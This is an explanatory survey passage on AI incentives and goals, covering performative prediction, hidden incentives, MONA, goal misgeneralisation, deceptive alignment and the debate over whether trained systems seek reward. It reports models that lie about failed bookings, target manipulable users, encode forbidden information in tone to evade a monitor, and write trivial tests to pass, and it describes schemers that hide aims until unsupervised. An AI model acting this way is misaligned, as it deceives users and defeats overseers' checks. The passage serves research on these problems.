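In the fair example 0.5 is stable, and 0 and 1 are optimal. In general neither property implies the other, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses. The stable and optimal forecasts can be close together. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin, and with one choice of their constants it lands heads with probability $0.7+0.1(q-0.5)$ when the forecast is $q$. The stable forecast is then about 0.722, which matches the real chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 0.75, which makes the real chance 0.725, an error few readers of the forecast would notice.

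Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and curved enough and a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge. They also show that stable and optimal models are close to each other under similar conditions, though how close depends on how strongly predictions affect the world. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, observe that stable models can have much higher losses than optimal ones, and develop algorithms that seek the optimum directly. Seeking the optimum is sensible if the loss captures everything the designer cares about, but for the fair it would mean deliberately building the second learner.

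In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study how to get honest forecasts when the forecasts themselves influence events. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they find cases in which the only self-consistent forecast is not the best-scoring one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, a best-scoring forecast that gives every outcome some chance is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 from the true distribution.

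A better-designed rule helps only a little. When there are two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule whose best report is as close to the truth as one likes, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the stakes then vary enormously with the probability, so an expert might earn millions for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to the truth. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and proposes a simple class of rules that deters it in a model with two outcomes and audits.

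Changing the learner works better. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning procedures end at or near self-consistent forecasts when they hold outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast. This removes the incentive to distort, but the forecast still affects the event. In one of their examples, a newspaper's program predicts the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate if published. A program that keeps retraining will settle at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above 0.6. An observer who knew the scoring rule, how readers respond and how the program learns would still need the starting forecast to say whether the bank was likely to survive.

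### Scoring forecasters against each other

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because the forecast changes the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. A forecast above 70 per cent triggers the extra care and so turns out too high, while a forecast of 70 or below turns out too low. Gradient descent on past outcomes would therefore move the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A program that optimised its score would forecast exactly 70 per cent. The patient would then miss the extra care, and the forecast would be only 20 points too low.

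The hospital could instead ask for a forecast of the risk under each course of action before choosing one. The forecasts would then no longer change the risks they describe, but they would still influence which action the doctors take, and therefore which forecast can be checked. If both forecasts are accurate, the doctors give extra care and the program's expected squared error is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. If the program wrongly puts the risk with extra care at 95 per cent, the doctors withhold it, and the accurate forecast of 90 per cent without extra care has an expected squared error of only 0.09. The program scores better when the doctors withhold care because the patient's death is then more likely and the outcome easier to predict.

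Hudson's remedy is to score at least two forecasters against each other. Forecaster $i$ receives

$$S_i=s(p_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(p_j),$$

where $n$ is the number of forecasters and $s(p_i)$ is an ordinary proper score for forecast $p_i$ on the action that the doctors took. The scores sum to zero, so a patient who is easy to predict helps everyone equally and benefits nobody. The doctors also need a rule for disagreements, and one that works is to believe the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose one program claims a 95 per cent risk with extra care and the other honestly says 20. The doctors give the care, the first program's expected error is 0.7225 against the second's 0.16, and the first loses by 0.5625. If both programs told the same lie they would tie at zero, and either could then gain by telling the truth.

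By the theorem, when the forecasters share the same correct knowledge, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this type can guarantee this. The theorem doesn't ensure accurate forecasts for actions the decision-maker doesn't take, though in an extension they can get these by randomising among acceptable actions.

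A version of this works for the fair. Suppose the site publishes the average of two forecasts, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and scores each program by how much smaller its squared error is than the other's. The gradient for the first program is

$$2(P-q_1)+2P'(q_1-q_2),$$

where $P'$ is the program's influence on the event. If the two programs are identical copies, $q_1-q_2$ is zero and the influence drops out. What remains is the step of the learner that holds outcomes fixed.

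Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. To give the models every opportunity to learn manipulation, Hudson let the training gradient pass through each forecast's effect on the decision. Models trained without the zero-sum score became the most accurate about whichever action the user chose, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the user's benefit levelled off early. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy and the user's benefit rose.

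In a second experiment Hudson began with models that already manipulated. Pairing each model with an exact copy of itself worked about as well as cutting the gradient through the user's decision. Pairing it with a slightly different version removed more of the manipulation, and did so faster. These results come from a toy environment, and Hudson lists more realistic tests and forecasters who know different things as open work.

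### Present, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for the difference between the two learners at the fair. An incentive is *present* if it exists in the sense used so far. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the rewarded behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour.

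Both forecasting programs have an incentive to sway the town, but only the second kind of learning reveals it. Even the program that learns this way may fail to act on the incentive. If the forecast changed sales by one ticket in a thousand, random variation might obscure the effect for years. Krueger and colleagues give a more familiar example, the test set, which is the data that engineers keep back to check a model. Fitting those cases would raise the measured performance, so the incentive exists, but engineers hide it by keeping the data away from the learner.

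This makes hidden incentives hard to confirm by observing a system's behaviour. A system that behaves well may be unable to respond to an incentive, or it may just need to be larger or trained for longer before it does. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tasks so simple that any learner able to respond to the incentive should do so.

In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected error in that round. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If each number normally has a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the same number every round adds about 0.25 to that number's error and removes the other's, for a total of about 1.25. The designers intend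 the program to predict well, and it fails the test if it gives up accuracy in one round to make the next easier.

In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. The agent's reward depends on its present and previous moves.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers set the discount $\gamma$ to 0, so that only the present reward counts. The gradient for the probability $p$ of defecting then has the same form as for the two headlines, $0.5\,p(1-p)$. It is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so the agent should learn to defect. The designers want it to defect, because that shows it is ignoring its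 influence on the future. Cooperating means that the learning process has responded to the hidden incentive.

### The same score with selection on top

Plain learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common technique in which many copies of a program learn side by side. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. In the tests, it ranked the copies by their performance on the last step of each interval. Adding this technique changed neither the score nor each copy's own learning rule.

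With large populations, the programs now often failed. In the dilemma, a copy that has been cooperating earns 0 on the final step, while one that has been defecting earns −1/2. Each copy's gradient pushes it toward defection, but selection keeps replacing defectors with cooperators. A larger population is more likely to contain a few strong cooperators by chance, and shorter intervals between rounds of selection give more chances to copy them before the gradient weakens their tendency to cooperate. The first test showed the same pattern.

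A longer time horizon explains only part of this cooperation. Some populations cooperated even when selection happened after every step and so depended on only one reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favours cooperation through a correlation, since a copy that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is now receiving the benefit. To separate the two explanations, they first replaced population-based training with an outer learner that adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

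Next they tried Q-learning with $\gamma=0$ and no selection, and the program cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in 3 of 5 runs. A program that mostly defects nearly always tries cooperation just after defecting, so it records about −1 for cooperating and keeps defecting. A program that mostly cooperates records about 0 for cooperating. If a few defections happen to earn high rewards and this program switches, it soon receives −1/2 repeatedly and switches back. The table of estimates has no entry for the previous move, so the program credits the present move with the effects of the last one.

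This result is more fragile than the headline number suggests. Of 30 runs, 10 ended in cooperation, and those runs needed a special start: one invented memory of defecting twice in a row and a first round that followed cooperation. Without that start, the program always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that a learner can respond to a long-term incentive by mistake even when $\gamma$ is set to 0.

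The researchers' remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. After a learner cooperates, it moves to another copy, and a different learner gets the benefit. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

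Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A user's interest in a topic grows each time the program puts an article on it at the top. Users who like what they see return more often, and others gradually leave. The program learns only to predict clicks, so it is similar to the news site's. Some drift in interests and in the mix of users occurs whatever the program does. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users narrowed more quickly, often to a single type within a few hundred steps. Selection caused more drift than plain training only among programs that were more than about 60 per cent accurate, and it caused less drift among those below that level.

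Context swapping did not help the recommender. The readers soon differed from one copy of the simulated town to another, so each swap gave the program readers it had not learned to predict. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to such cases, which would probably include most real websites.

### Training one step at a time

Later work has tried to keep long-term incentives hidden on purpose while still getting useful long-term behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted learning with far-sighted advice. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Where ordinary reinforcement learning uses the whole return, MONA uses only

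$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will prove later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what actually happens. The system can thus learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer beforehand. In the terms of the causal diagrams, this removes the control incentive on later states and rewards.

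In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and the reward for the program depended on passing those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial tests, followed by bad programs that passed them. Training with MONA led to lower scores on the measured reward but higher scores on a separate set of good tests. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also trained the model's test writing.

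In another experiment, the model rewrote each loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The data were constructed so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

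In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model received a reward for mentioning nationality. The model still did not mention it, and kept hiding it in the tone. The researchers think the original model was already so reluctant to mention nationality that it rarely did so during training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a system sometimes does, so an incentive can have no visible effect if the rewarded behaviour never occurs.

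MONA protects only against schemes that take more than one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that lists the expected answers, because this earns its reward immediately. The method also misses good strategies that no overseer would have recognised. The overseer's approval must not depend on results either. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on running a frozen copy of the model to the end and checking the loan decision, the hidden signals came back.

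*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small language model trained on approval from simulated users. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so a single reply could be enough to win approval. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model's earlier safety training and the procedure's reliance on random sampling to explore might well have prevented it from learning to manipulate. When a booking failed without the user seeing it, the model learned to say that it had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded encouragement. When only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, it learned to identify them from the information it had about them and treated the others properly.

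The users were language models, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so the results do not measure how common such behaviour would be among real users. But the results do show that short conversations do not prevent this behaviour when the person giving the score can be swayed within a single conversation.

### Does gradient descent remove the attempt?

AI safety researchers disagree about what this implies for a powerful predictor trained by gradient descent on past data. One side expects training to remove any attempt to influence events. If part of the model distorts a prediction to make later events easier to forecast, that prediction is slightly less accurate. The gradient reflects the loss of accuracy but not the later benefit, so training weakens whatever caused the distortion. The first learner at the fair behaves like this, since every step undoes part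 of any departure from the truth.

The other side replies that a model might have a general ability to plan and still predict honestly throughout training, when influence would gain it nothing. It would then behave the same as a harmless model and have the same gradient. They argue that hard prediction problems reward general abilities, so training may well produce such planners. The first side answers that the planner would have to develop gradually. An early, clumsy version would sometimes mistake training for real use, distort a prediction and lose accuracy, and the gradient would weaken it. They add that nobody expects training to produce a model that predicts well in training and then displays nothing but error messages, even though such a model would fit the data equally well.

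The argument about gradients seems right, but it covers only influence that reduces accuracy at the time. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both come true, and each has an expected squared error of 0.09. Training would therefore not penalise a model with some tendency to settle on the forecast that ruins the bank. The argument also hardly covers a model that searches among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Hudson lists such a search and unexpected generalisation from historical data to live use among the ways a predictor could become manipulative even though no gradient runs through its influence. Whether training produces such a search is a question about the trained system's own objective.

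### Selection by developers and markets

Hudson's list also includes selection by something other than gradient descent, such as population-based training or economic competition. Developers select too when they train several versions of a system, compare them and release the one that does best. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version from the point in training with the highest user approval, "as would be chosen in practice". In their simulations, harmful behaviour grew more extreme as training went on, so a developer who chose by approval would tend to pick a more harmful version than one who stopped training early.

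The fair example shows how such a choice can undo an honest learning process. Two programs, each in its own town, start with a forecast of 0.9, and both treat outcomes as fixed when they learn. One retrains completely after every fair, while the other moves only a tenth of the way. After ten fairs, the first is almost exactly at 0.5, with an expected error of 0.25. The second is still at about 0.77, with an expected error of about 0.236. A buyer who compares their records will prefer the second program, although it has learned less and is still influencing its town. If the buyer's other programs then copy its learning rate and starting forecast, the incentive will have shaped the product even though neither learning rule responded to it.

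This depends on the towns being separate. If both programs forecast the same fair, they face the same unpredictability, and the program closer to the truth gets the better record. Context swapping and zero-sum scoring work for a similar reason, because a program's rivals share whatever it gains by making the world easier to predict. Competition among forecasters of one public event should therefore favour honesty, at least while no forecaster knows much more than the rest. Competition among platforms that each have their own users is more worrying, because a platform keeps the benefit of making its users more predictable or easier to please.

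The strength of this selection in real markets is uncertain. Hudson mentions economic competition without testing it, and the populations in Krueger and colleagues' experiments made exact copies of their winners every few steps. Companies copy each other slowly and imperfectly, and they fail for many reasons besides a poor score. But making a learning rule short-sighted deals with only one of the processes that act on the system. The people who decide which version to keep may still be looking at a whole year of results.

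## Whether a trained system seeks what it was rewarded for

Suppose the news site's recommender has learned to show readers the stories they click on, and its makers then stop training it and install it in a second town. Two explanations fit everything it did in the first town. It may aim at clicks, and would then work out what the new readers click on and show them that. Or it may have acquired a habit of showing stories about feuds because these drew clicks in the first town, and it would keep showing them even to readers who find them dull. The third step of the argument about harm, that the trained system keeps behaving in the same way, could mean that it keeps seeking clicks or that it keeps showing feuds.

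### Optimised for a score or optimising for one

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system has been optimised to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimises for. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which is good at keeping water in a bottle because somebody searched through possible shapes for one that would, though the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper calls a system an *optimiser* only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that rate highly on an objective represented inside the system. Good results alone can't show that a system is an optimiser, because the definition depends on how the system works.

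Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through parameters. It may sometimes produce a second one, such as a neural network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and the objective it searches with its *mesa-objective*. If $O_{\text{base}}$ is the score and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ the mesa-objective, then

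$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb E\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big].$$

The learning process selects the parameters $\theta$ by how well the resulting policy scores. A network's mesa-objective affects its score only through the policy, so two networks that behave the same way in training score equally well even if their mesa-objectives differ. In ordinary reinforcement learning, only the learning process receives the reward, so the parameters can at best come to contain a representation of it.

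In the paper's example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to a door or to a red object, and either would be consistent with its past rewards.

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect a trained system to pursue a *proxy*, an objective that went along with the score in training, rather than the score itself. Many objectives fit the same training data, and some of them will be simpler than the score. Pursuing a proxy also takes less computation. A child who cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who dislikes pain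 would not. A system may also learn proxies first, because knowing how a proxy leads to the score doesn't help until the system can affect the proxy. They admit that the comparison with evolution would not hold up under close scrutiny, and that no complete theory predicts which objective a network will learn.

A system that pursues a proxy for its reward can cause harm that the reward gives it no incentive to cause. Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded for clean floors but learns to aim for sweeping up dust instead. If it later finds a way to scatter the dust, it will do so and sweep it up again. A robot that aims to fill its dust bag may empty the plant pots. In both cases, the robot would have earned more reward by keeping the floors clean.

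A system might also learn what the score is without adopting it as an aim. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent on a small grid that runs five times. The designers reward it for reaching corner A and adjust its parameters after each of the first two runs, but not after the later ones. The agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. If it goes to B in the first run, the adjustment will send it to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. With $n$ runs after training, waiting gives $n$ visits to B, which is better for the agent than going there immediately whenever $n$ is more than 1.

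They call this *deceptive alignment*. It requires that the agent have an objective extending beyond the next adjustment, know that training is selecting it and roughly what for, and expect the threat of adjustment to end. An agent that cared only about the current run would go straight to B, and training would correct it. The example shows that such behaviour is consistent, but does not estimate how likely training is to produce an agent that meets these conditions.

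### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment much like the maze with red doors. They used CoinRun, a simple video game that generates a new level each time. The agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent could earn the reward either by seeking the coin or by just running to the right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

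The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent in new surroundings keeps its abilities and scores badly because it appears to pursue something else. To separate this from plain incompetence, they compare how probable the agent's path $\tau$ is under two models, one of agents that seek some reward and one of policies that need not seek anything:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

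Researchers calculated how probable a policy's path through a small grid was under a goal-seeking model and under another model. When a policy headed for the place where the goal used to be, its path was several million times more probable under the goal-seeking model. When a policy had memorised one route and got stuck after its starting point changed, its path was more probable under the other model. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

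The agents lost reward by running past the coin, so this isn't reward hacking. The theorems about incomplete scores don't apply either, because the reward was exactly what the designers wanted. Someone reasoning from the incentives alone would have predicted that the agents would collect the coin.

Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to find out what the agents were pursuing. Each agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. This suggested that the agent was heading for the end wall. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor and critic had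 learned different proxies from the same rewards.

In another test, the reward in training was a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so something other than the reward had made it favour colour over shape. In a third test, agents earned reward for opening chests with keys, and chests were twice as common as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues say that none of this demonstrates mesa-optimisation, since an agent can run to the right without searching through plans.

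*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the CoinRun result. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got a moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent, but the difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters. Varying the coin's position during training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent could find coins anywhere in the level after training with them spread over only the rightmost fifth.

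If the levels that separate the two aims are much rarer than that, they may have little effect on ordinary training. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, and an agent that just runs right picks it up by accident in half of those. It collects 0.9995 coins per level on average, compared with 1 for an agent that seeks coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the agent's largest *regret* instead, which is the largest gap in any kind of level between its expected score and the best possible one. By that measure, the first agent's shortfall is 0.5 rather than 0.0005. In theory, an idealised version of this training guarantees robustness against goal misgeneralisation. The practical versions do better than standard training but still sometimes fail, and they require designers to be able to generate training levels that separate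 the two aims.

### Reward as a cause of habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner disputes that a trained system should be expected to aim at reward. This goes further than the claim that a system may learn the wrong proxy. The essay defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. The recommender would be one if it chose to add false entries to the click log rather than serve real visitors whose clicks went unrecorded. This definition concerns an agent's choices, unlike that of a mesa-optimiser, so an agent can meet it without internal search or an explicit representation of reward.

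Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The button triggers an update that makes the robot's recent choices more likely in similar situations. Those choices depended on things like where the rubbish was and how to grip it, so the update strengthens responses to rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its history has given it a reason to want that. Turner asks why a robot early in training would act on the thought that tidying leads to reward, when a robot working in a blue room might just as well act on the thought that tidying leads to blue walls.

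Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward, in reply to the objection that such selection should produce agents that seek reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the goal. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things. This shows that what a system was selected for can differ from what it aims at, though it doesn't show how often the two differ.

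He also argues that theorems guaranteeing that an algorithm will find an optimal policy don't support the opposing view. *Value iteration*, for example, keeps an estimate of the value of every state and repeatedly passes each value back to the states that lead there. If a drug on the far side of the world carried an enormous reward, its value would eventually spread to wherever the agent was, and the agent would set off to get it. A real agent doesn't learn about every state like this, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself. A capable agent that already aims at tidying might also avoid pressing the button, because it could foresee that the resulting update would make it less interested in tidying.

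In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to *model-free* policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't learn a model of the world to plan with. These include REINFORCE and PPO, the method used to train the CoinRun agents. Those agents fit his argument, since they repeated behaviour learned in training even when it took them past the reward. But they had little capacity to represent reward itself, so they are weak evidence about systems that can.

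### The case that training favours seeking reward

In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a strong objection. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score better than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should tend to select for it. His argument allows for imperfect gradient descent, as long as the actions that earn reward differ from those that complete the task often enough to matter. Christiano thinks they will unless designers take extraordinary care. He also considers the human case uninformative, because brains do much more than learn from reward.

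For example, suppose a language model answers readers' questions for the news site, and an editor gives a point for each answer she believes is right. She is wrong about 5 questions in every 100. A model that aims at true answers scores 95, and one that aims at her approval scores 100. Training therefore pushes the model away from the stated goal, if only slightly. But the model need not end up seeking approval, because it could also score 100 by aiming at true answers and learning the editor's mistakes one by one as exceptions.

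If the site kept changing editors, a model that had only learned one editor's mistakes would have no help with the next, while a model that works out what each editor will approve could keep scoring 100. Varied training, the remedy for CoinRun, could therefore favour a general pursuit of reward here. Turner allows that a broad curriculum might have a similar effect. Tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets all involve reward, so training on many of them might strengthen thoughts about reward in every task, but each task's own habits in only one. He adds that this training strengthens the rewarded activities just as much.

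Much of the dispute is about whether an agent settles on its aims before it understands reward. In the discussion under Turner's essay, Wei Dai describes an agent that receives its reward as one of its inputs. A curious agent would notice that its behaviour affects this number and might consider trying to raise it. Training would then favour any small change that made it more inclined to try. Quintin Pope answers that the gradient cannot strengthen this behaviour if the agent never tries it. Steven Byrnes thinks that an agent whose early rewards coincide with finished tasks might come to want the reward, the finished task or both. He thinks an agent that wants only the finished task might then avoid experiences that would change what it wants, but he would still soften the essay's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily".

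This question of order is harder for language models, which are trained on text about machine learning, including reward, before they are rewarded for anything. The concept is therefore already available when training with reward begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse how such prior training changes the starting point. His argument about the robot doesn't carry over directly, because the robot finds out about the button only after its habits have formed.

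Some systems are built to seek reward. If a program predicts the reward of each possible plan and then carries out the plan with the highest prediction, its objective is predicted reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, but considers it irrelevant to the systems that engineers train. A practical planner's predictions also have to generalise, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that training does not determine what a learned model of reward will predict in unfamiliar situations. In the maze with blue doors, such a planner might predict a reward from a red vase and walk to it.

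Part of the disagreement is about words. In the same discussion, Richard Ngo recommends distinguishing the learning algorithm's target from the policy's target, and never referring to the target of "the agent", which could mean either. Biologists can say that evolution optimises for fitness without claiming that people do. In these terms, clicks are the target of the process that trains the recommender, and the target of the recommender's policy is still to be determined. Turner's central claim can still be made in these terms, and so can Christiano's prediction that the two targets will converge as systems come to understand their situation.

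### Patterns that cause their own selection

The *behavioural selection model*, which AI safety researchers proposed in 2025, makes room for both predictions. Its unit is the *cognitive pattern*, any part of a system's internal computation that influences its actions. A pattern is more likely to influence the finished system if, during training, it leads to actions that cause training to keep it. The relevant events form a chain:

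$$\text{actions}\to\text{results}\to\text{reward}\to\text{selection}\to\text{influence in use}\to\text{later consequences}.$$

A pattern can do well by aiming at any point on this chain, as long as doing so brings about the reward. *Fitness-seekers* aim at the reward, or at selection and the influence that follows from it, for its own sake. *Schemers* aim at some long-term consequence and seek selection because they can influence that consequence more once they are in use. The deceptively aligned agent on the grid is a schemer. *Kludges* are collections of learned proxies, mostly for things that come before the reward, such as pleasing the user or writing code that passes the tests.

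If one way of behaving scores best in training, the best-adapted systems will behave that way whether or not they seek reward. They would all exploit a flaw in the score if doing so raised their score. So when a language model cheats on a programming test, an observer learns that cheating was rewarded in training or resembled something that was, but can't tell whether the model was seeking the reward.

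Suppose a language model writes the news site's headlines, and its makers trained it by rewarding clicks. The three kinds of pattern would then differ in use roughly as follows.

| Pattern | It finds that it can edit the click log | It learns that nobody will check or retrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker, aiming at recorded clicks | Adds false clicks | Keeps raising the recorded count by any available means |
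| Schemer | Edits the log only if this helps it stay in use or gain power | Drops the clicks and pursues its long-term goal |
| Kludge, with a habit of writing about feuds | Probably leaves the log alone, unless training rewarded similar edits | Goes on writing about feuds |

These differences matter more as systems become more capable. A more capable fitness-seeker would find new ways to get reward, perhaps by controlling the people who give it. A schemer might disable oversight or influence the training of later systems. A kludge is less likely to competently carry out a plan unlike anything in its training, though it can still do a lot of ordinary damage.

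The model shows which patterns can survive training, but when several survive equally well, predicting which one a given system will have requires further assumptions. The model also leaves out the possibility that a system able to think about its own aims may notice that they conflict and revise them, as people sometimes do. Such reflection might be the main influence on what advanced systems pursue. Systems that have lasting memory and communicate with one another might also pick up aims from each other after training. Similarly, much of what motivates people today comes from culture rather than directly from what natural selection favoured in their ancestors.

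### Characters learned before any reward

Another account starts from what a language model has learned before anyone rewards it. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict how documents continue, which requires it to represent the people in them, real and fictional. In *post-training*, developers then adjust the model on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that post-training mainly selects and refines one of the characters the model can already simulate. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and they say the idea is not original to them.

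To predict the effect of rewarding an answer, they ask what sort of character would give it. A strict version treats training as an inference about the character $c$ from an answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$P(c\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c).$$

Suppose the headline writer is initially 95 per cent likely to be a conscientious journalist and 5 per cent likely to be a cynical one. The conscientious one would choose an alarming headline one time in ten, and the cynical one eight times in ten. Rewarding one alarming headline raises the probability that the writer is cynical to about 30 per cent, and rewarding a second raises it to about 77 per cent. A cynical writer may also lie to readers who write in with questions. Lying brings in no clicks, so it can't be predicted from the incentives, but an observer who asked what kind of writer this was might expect it.

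The behavioural selection model emphasises how a pattern's behaviour contributes to its own survival, while the persona model gives more weight to $P(c)$, which describes the characters available from pretraining and how readily the language model adopts each. The two are compatible, since pretraining might supply the candidates and reward might select among them. But they suggest different precautions. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, which would make little sense if only the rewards mattered.

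Their evidence includes several cases in which narrow training had wide effects. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests later expressed a desire to harm people, but not if the training prompts had asked for insecure code. Another model was trained on many versions of a statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When researchers told it to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training contained no examples of doing so. Researchers also found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that controlled much of the harmful behaviour produced by narrow training. This feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

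Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one view, the underlying model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, the model is an alien agent that plays the character for its own purposes and could stop. Between these, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For instance, the news site's program could change columnist whenever a reader's attention flagged, and it would then pursue clicks even if every columnist it could imitate cared only about the truth.

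One of their experiments shows how hard it is to tell these views apart. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and had the model continue the user's words. The model made the coin land on the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and on the poisoning plan 1 per cent of the time. Across many variants, the post-trained model favoured the outcomes the Assistant prefers, while the model before post-training stayed near even odds. The post-trained model may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into text the model was supposed to write as the user.

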